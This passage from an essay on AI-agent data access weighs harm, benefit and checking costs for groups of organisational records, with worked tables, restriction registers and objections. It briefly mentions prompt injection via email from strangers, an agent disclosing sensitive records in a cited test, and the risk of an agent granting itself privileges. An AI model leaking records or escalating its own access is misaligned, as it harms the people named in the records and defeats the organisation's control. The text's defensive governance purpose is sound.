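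The advice also leaves the hardest judgement to the organisation. An administrator cannot tell from "the minimum its task requires" whether an agent that helps project managers should have access to 100,000 old project files. In a draft paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public how to set minimum access for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do.

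### Pricing a group of records

An organisation can answer the question for a group of records at a time, using the same comparison of harms that can rank single files for reviewers. To admit a record means to put it within an agent's reach. The calculation needs four figures:

- *p* is the share of the group that is sensitive for the people the agent serves.
- *H* is the expected harm of admitting one sensitive record.
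- *B* is the expected benefit of admitting one harmless record.
- *c* is the cost of checking one record.

Compared with a perfect decision about every record, the average loss per record is then:

- *pH* if the organisation admits the whole group;
- (1 − *p*)*B* if it withholds the whole group;
- *c* + *mpH* + *f*(1 − *p*)*B* if it checks each record, where *m* is the share of sensitive records that the checker misses and *f* is the share of harmless records that it wrongly flags.

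*H* is much smaller than the damage from a leak, because an agent never opens most of the records it can reach. Suppose that in a year an agent retrieves one in 20 of the sensitive records and discloses 11.2 per cent of those, as GPT-5 did in the test by Fu and colleagues. If each disclosure does £9,000 of harm, *H* is about £50 (0.05 × 0.112 × £9,000). If the agent uses one harmless record in 50 and each use saves £20 of somebody's time, *B* is £0.40. *H* is lower for an agent that can write only to its user, and higher for one that reads email from strangers, who can attempt prompt injection.

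The example below uses those values of *H* and *B* for three groups of 100,000 records. Human review costs £2 per record, based on four minutes at £30 an hour. A classifier costs £0.01 per record, misses 20 per cent of sensitive records and flags 27.2 per cent of harmless ones. Its error rates come from the best local method in Larooij and Graus's study, though that method classified sentences rather than whole records. The other figures are invented.

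For the group in which 2 per cent of records are sensitive, the classifier's loss works out as follows:

1. Running it on 100,000 records costs £1,000.
2. It misses 400 of the 2,000 sensitive records, which at £50 each is £20,000.
3. It wrongly flags 26,656 of the 98,000 harmless records, which at £0.40 each is about £10,700.
4. The total is about £31,700.

| Share sensitive | Admit all | Withhold all | Use the classifier | Have a person check each record |
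|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | **£5,000** | £40,000 | £12,900 | £200,000 or more |
| 2% | £100,000 | £39,200 | **£31,700** | £200,000 or more |
| 60% | £3,000,000 | **£16,000** | £605,400 | £200,000 or more |

With these figures, the organisation should admit a group of records if less than about 0.3 per cent of it is sensitive, and withhold it if the share is above about 2.7 per cent. The classifier is worth using only between those two shares. Much of the disagreement over whether to list exclusions or require approval first therefore comes from different assumptions about how common sensitive records are. A company whose shared drive is mostly meeting notes and product manuals can reasonably open it to agents with listed exceptions, but doing the same with an HR department's files would be reckless.

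Having a person check every record is never worthwhile in this example, because withholding the whole group never loses more than £0.40 per record. It can be worthwhile when each record matters more. Suppose the company has 1,000 project summaries that staff use constantly, *B* is £5, *H* is £500 and 5 per cent of the summaries are sensitive. Withholding them all loses £4,750, and using the classifier loses about £6,300. With a reviewer who misses 5 per cent of the sensitive summaries and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the harmless ones, the loss is about £3,700, including the cost of the reviewer's time. But if the reviewer were as inaccurate as the unaided participants in the Glasgow experiment, the loss would be about £20,300, and withholding everything would be better.

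The Energy Department's search for nuclear secrets cost about $3,300 for each page withdrawn. It was worth the money only if the expected harm from leaving such a page open was more than $3,300.

Choosing the right groups can save more than buying a better classifier. Suppose that 1,800 of the 2,000 sensitive records in the 2 per cent group are in one set of 3,000 files, such as the personnel folders. The company could withhold those files, losing £480, and admit the other 97,000, losing £10,000. The total loss of £10,480 is a third of the loss from running the classifier on the whole group.

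### When the sum goes wrong

A group of files with a low average risk can still contain one whose release would be disastrous. After the Northern Irish police published a hidden worksheet, £119 million was set aside for compensation. Suppose that the group with 0.1 per cent sensitive records might also contain a file like that, which the agent would release if it had access. If the chance that the group contains such a file is more than about 1 in 12,000, the company should use the classifier instead of admitting everything. If it is more than about 1 in 880, the company should withhold the whole group.

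An ordinary sample would not detect a chance that small. Somebody has to look for such files deliberately, by asking what could ruin the organisation or endanger people and then searching for lists of staff, customers or informants, including in hidden worksheets. Expected harm also understates the danger of a loss that would close the company, because a bankrupt company cannot make up the loss later. The organisation should leave these files out of the calculation and withhold them from every agent that does not need them for a specific task.

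The formula adds up harm one record at a time, so it would assign no harm to the desk-clearing notice, the staffing sheet or the HR director's calendar, although together they could reveal seven dismissals. If early discovery would cost Brenda's employer £20,000, the company should count that sum against the combination. Withholding any one of the records would avoid most of the cost, so the company should withhold the information staff would miss least, such as the HR director's meeting titles. If staff can't easily do without any of the records, the company can give them to separate agents.

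Nobody has a reliable way to assess the risk of combining information in ways people have not thought of. Booth and colleagues ask how to judge the sensitivity of data once an agent has aggregated it, and whether the user may see the combined answer.

A company seldom knows *p*, the share of its records that are sensitive, so somebody has to read a random sample. Checking 400 records at £2 each costs £800. If eight are sensitive, the best estimate is 2 per cent, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9 to 3.9 per cent. The classifier is cheaper at the low end of that range and withholding everything is cheaper at the high end, so the sample does not settle which to choose. If the true share is 3.9 per cent, using the classifier costs about £12,000 more than withholding everything. If it is 0.9 per cent, withholding everything costs about £19,000 more than using the classifier.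 The classifier is therefore the safer choice, and a larger sample might not be worth its cost.

Showing that a group has few enough sensitive records to admit takes more reading. If readers find no sensitive records in a sample of 400, the true share could still plausibly be as high as about 0.75 per cent, which is above the 0.3 per cent limit. Reading about 1,000 records and finding none would be enough, and would cost roughly £2,000. These figures assume that the readers recognise sensitive records when they see them.

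### Deciding by function

The organisation should group its records by function, as archivists do in macroappraisal. *A Framework for Technology-Assisted Sensitivity Review* (McDonald, 2019), a doctoral thesis at Glasgow, explains why this used to work well for government paper records. Officials kept documents in a structured filing plan, from which a reviewer could reliably tell what a file was about and what sensitivities to expect. Digital collections often lack that structure. A company can still group records by the site, mailbox or system that holds them, but it should expect shared mailboxes and general chat channels to contain many kinds of material, and sample those more heavily.

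Organisations also need to divide their agents by function. IMDA suggests separating an IT helpdesk agent from one that answers HR questions, to limit what each can reach. An organisation with 20 groups of records and five agents has 100 decisions to make, one for each agent and group of records. Most will be obvious, such as keeping contracts from the IT helpdesk agent, which has no use for them, so the organisation needs the sums only for the rest.

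Some decisions should never be left to an agent. IMDA describes how Dayos, a Singapore software company, replaced its IT ticket system with an agent after scoring each type of request by how severe a mistake would be, whether somebody could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles about 60 per cent of tickets alone, such as password resets. For another 30 per cent, it proposes a solution for an engineer to approve. It does not handle the last 10 per cent, which include changes to permissions. The six security agencies likewise say that agents must not modify their own privileges. Otherwise, an agent that could not open a file might grant itself access.

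### An owner, a reason and an end date

Each restriction should go into a register that records who is responsible for it, why it exists and when it ends. Brenda's employer might have entries like these:

| Records | Agents that may use them | Owner | Reason | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restructuring plan | The HR director's | HR director | Names people who do not yet know | Day of the announcement |
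| Titles of the HR director's meetings | The HR director's | HR director | Could reveal the dismissals in combination with other records | Day of the announcement |
| Old travel policies | All, but only for questions about past trips | Head of finance | Staff could claim at the wrong rate | None, with a yearly review |
| Whistleblowers' reports | None | Head of compliance | The law limits who may know the names | None, with a yearly review |

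The owner should be a job rather than a named person, because people leave. Poireault reports that 35 per cent of organisations in the Syskit survey said former employees' files remained available to active users. Nobody is responsible for restricting access to those files, or for opening a harmless one that a former manager restricted. Agents need owners as well. IMDA recommends a central register that links every agent to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and the Digital Transformation Agency requires Australian agencies to assign responsibility for their agents.

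The reason for a restriction should state the harm and who would suffer it. Just writing "confidential" gives a later reviewer nothing to check. If the reason is that seven people do not yet know they are losing their jobs, the reviewer can tell that the restriction is no longer needed once they have been told.

Archivists use end dates to open closed records, while security officials usually use them to end access. IMDA recommends permissions that last for a set time or a single session. The Australian Signals Directorate's *ISM September 2026 changes* (2026) tells organisations to review the permissions of outside applications at least every six months and revoke any that are excessive. The Digital Transformation Agency warns that failing to shut down old agents also leaves "lingering access".

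An organisation needs end dates both for agents' access and for restrictions on it, and can choose which to use for a group of records by the share that are sensitive. Agents' access to HR investigations should expire unless the owner renews it, so that the files are closed if the owner forgets. Project files should open to agents by default once a restriction reaches its end date, unless the owner renews it.

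### Checking both kinds of mistake

After its 2006 audit, ISOO asked agencies to handle declassification better. Its director also wrote to the head of every agency, asking them to sample their current secrets routinely to check whether each deserved its classification, and to make it easier for staff to challenge one. An organisation that runs agents should likewise sample both what it withholds from them and what it lets them see, and make it easier for staff to challenge what is withheld.

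It is more efficient to sample the records that the agent retrieved, using its log, than to sample at random from everything it could open, most of which it will never retrieve. Every two weeks at Dayos, a reviewer examines a cross-section of the tickets that the agent handled alone. The company can tolerate finding mistakes late because somebody can reverse every one of them. Where the agent writes to customers, checks should come sooner and concentrate on messages that left the company.

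The search software could log when a blocked record would have been among the best matches for a request, without passing any of its text to the agent. Someone entitled to read the record could then check a sample of these cases. This would show which restrictions actually hinder people, and would give a better estimate of *B* than guessing. The log itself needs protection, because a list of who asked about redundancy terms is sensitive too.

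ISOO reports that after the CIA marked records for withdrawal from 55 boxes of State Department intelligence files, the National Archives saved effort by leaving each box unprocessed until a researcher asked for it. The archive then dealt with that box as quickly as possible. A company's reviewers could likewise start with the withheld files that staff request, but only if staff can tell that something is missing.

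Staff can challenge a restriction only if they know about it. When an agent leaves out a blocked record, it should tell the user that a restriction affected the answer and whom to ask. It should name the group of records rather than the file, since a file's title can give the secret away. For a few groups, such as records about an unannounced takeover, even the group's name would reveal too much. Staff without access can't challenge those restrictions, so someone independent of the records' owner should check them more often.

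A challenge also needs a deadline, or it will sit in a queue, as appeals against American classification decisions do. If the owner has not answered within, say, ten working days, the decision could pass to a colleague in another department. People should also be able to challenge an agent's access. An employee who finds that an agent can read a complaint about her should not have to prove that the complaint has leaked before somebody removes the agent's access.

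### Objections

#### The figures are guesses

Nobody can say whether *H* is £50 or £80, and a sum based on guesses may look more scientific than it is. But the decision often doesn't depend on the exact figure. If *B* stays at £0.40 and the classifier's error rates stay the same, these are the values of *H* for which each decision in the worked example is still the cheapest:

| Share sensitive | Cheapest decision | Holds if *H* is |
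|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Admit all | Below about £148 |
| 2% | Use the classifier | Between about £7 and £69 |
| 60% | Withhold all | Above about £0.90 |

The company can decide on the last group without debating what a leak would cost, since nobody would put the cost of a leaked HR file below 90 pence. It should spend its time on groups like the middle one, where a reasonable change in the estimate would change the decision.

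#### Managers will choose figures that suit them

A manager can claim that any leak would be a catastrophe in order to keep a folder closed, or set *H* close to zero after promising the board quick results from AI. Comparing estimates across the organisation makes both harder. If the finance director claims that a leak of the department's minutes would cost £50,000 but has left them on a site that all staff can open, either the estimate or the site's permissions must be wrong. It also helps if the harm is estimated by someone who doesn't benefit from the agent.

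#### It is too much work

A firm with 20 employees will not sample its folders or keep a register of 100 decisions. It could start by limiting each agent to its user's permissions, blocking a short list of folders such as payroll, disciplinary cases and legal advice, and letting each agent write only to its own user until somebody approves more. Some information would still be wrongly released or withheld, but the fewer records and staff a firm has, the less it would gain from sampling and a register.

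Larger organisations have less excuse. Poireault reports that 91 per cent of respondents to the Syskit survey were confident they could see which agents were active and what those agents could reach, but most had no formal policy on what agents may access. Without a policy, an administrator who can see an agent's access has little basis for deciding whether it is appropriate.

#### People have rights that a cost sum ignores

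The person harmed by a wrong release is often not the one who benefits from the agent. Withholding the first group in the example would cost staff time worth almost £40,000. On that calculation, admitting the group would be justified even if it were certain to cause £30,000 of harm to one employee whose medical file was in it. She would have every reason to object, because nobody asked her whether she would accept the risk for her colleagues' convenience.

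The ICO explains that British data protection law gives people the right to see information about them, to have it corrected or erased, and to object to how an organisation uses it. If using an agent is likely to put people's information at high risk, the organisation must carry out a formal assessment first. It must also consider whether the agent might infer something sensitive, such as an illness, from records that do not mention it.

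The objection also applies to how the method estimates *B*. Part of the benefit of admitting 100,000 records is the chance that some will be useful, and the ICO says this is not a good enough reason to give an agent access to personal information. The organisation needs a purpose first, and may then use only the information that purpose requires.

The organisation should first remove every record that the agent may not lawfully use for its task, then do the calculation only for the rest. A low *p* can never justify letting the newsletter agent read sick notes. This step will also exclude some groups of records that seem to carry little risk, particularly old mailboxes, where almost every message contains personal information.

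The law does not always favour withholding. The same British rule that limits personal information to what is necessary also requires it to be "adequate". An HR agent that sees only half of a disciplinary file may help a manager reach an unfair decision about the employee the restriction was meant to protect. Organisations must also weigh the drawbacks of each lawful option. Once an organisation has established that an agent may use a group of customer letters to answer complaints, it still has to decide whether to give the agent all of them, filter them with a classifier or have somebody read them first, and a bad choice will leave some customers worse off.
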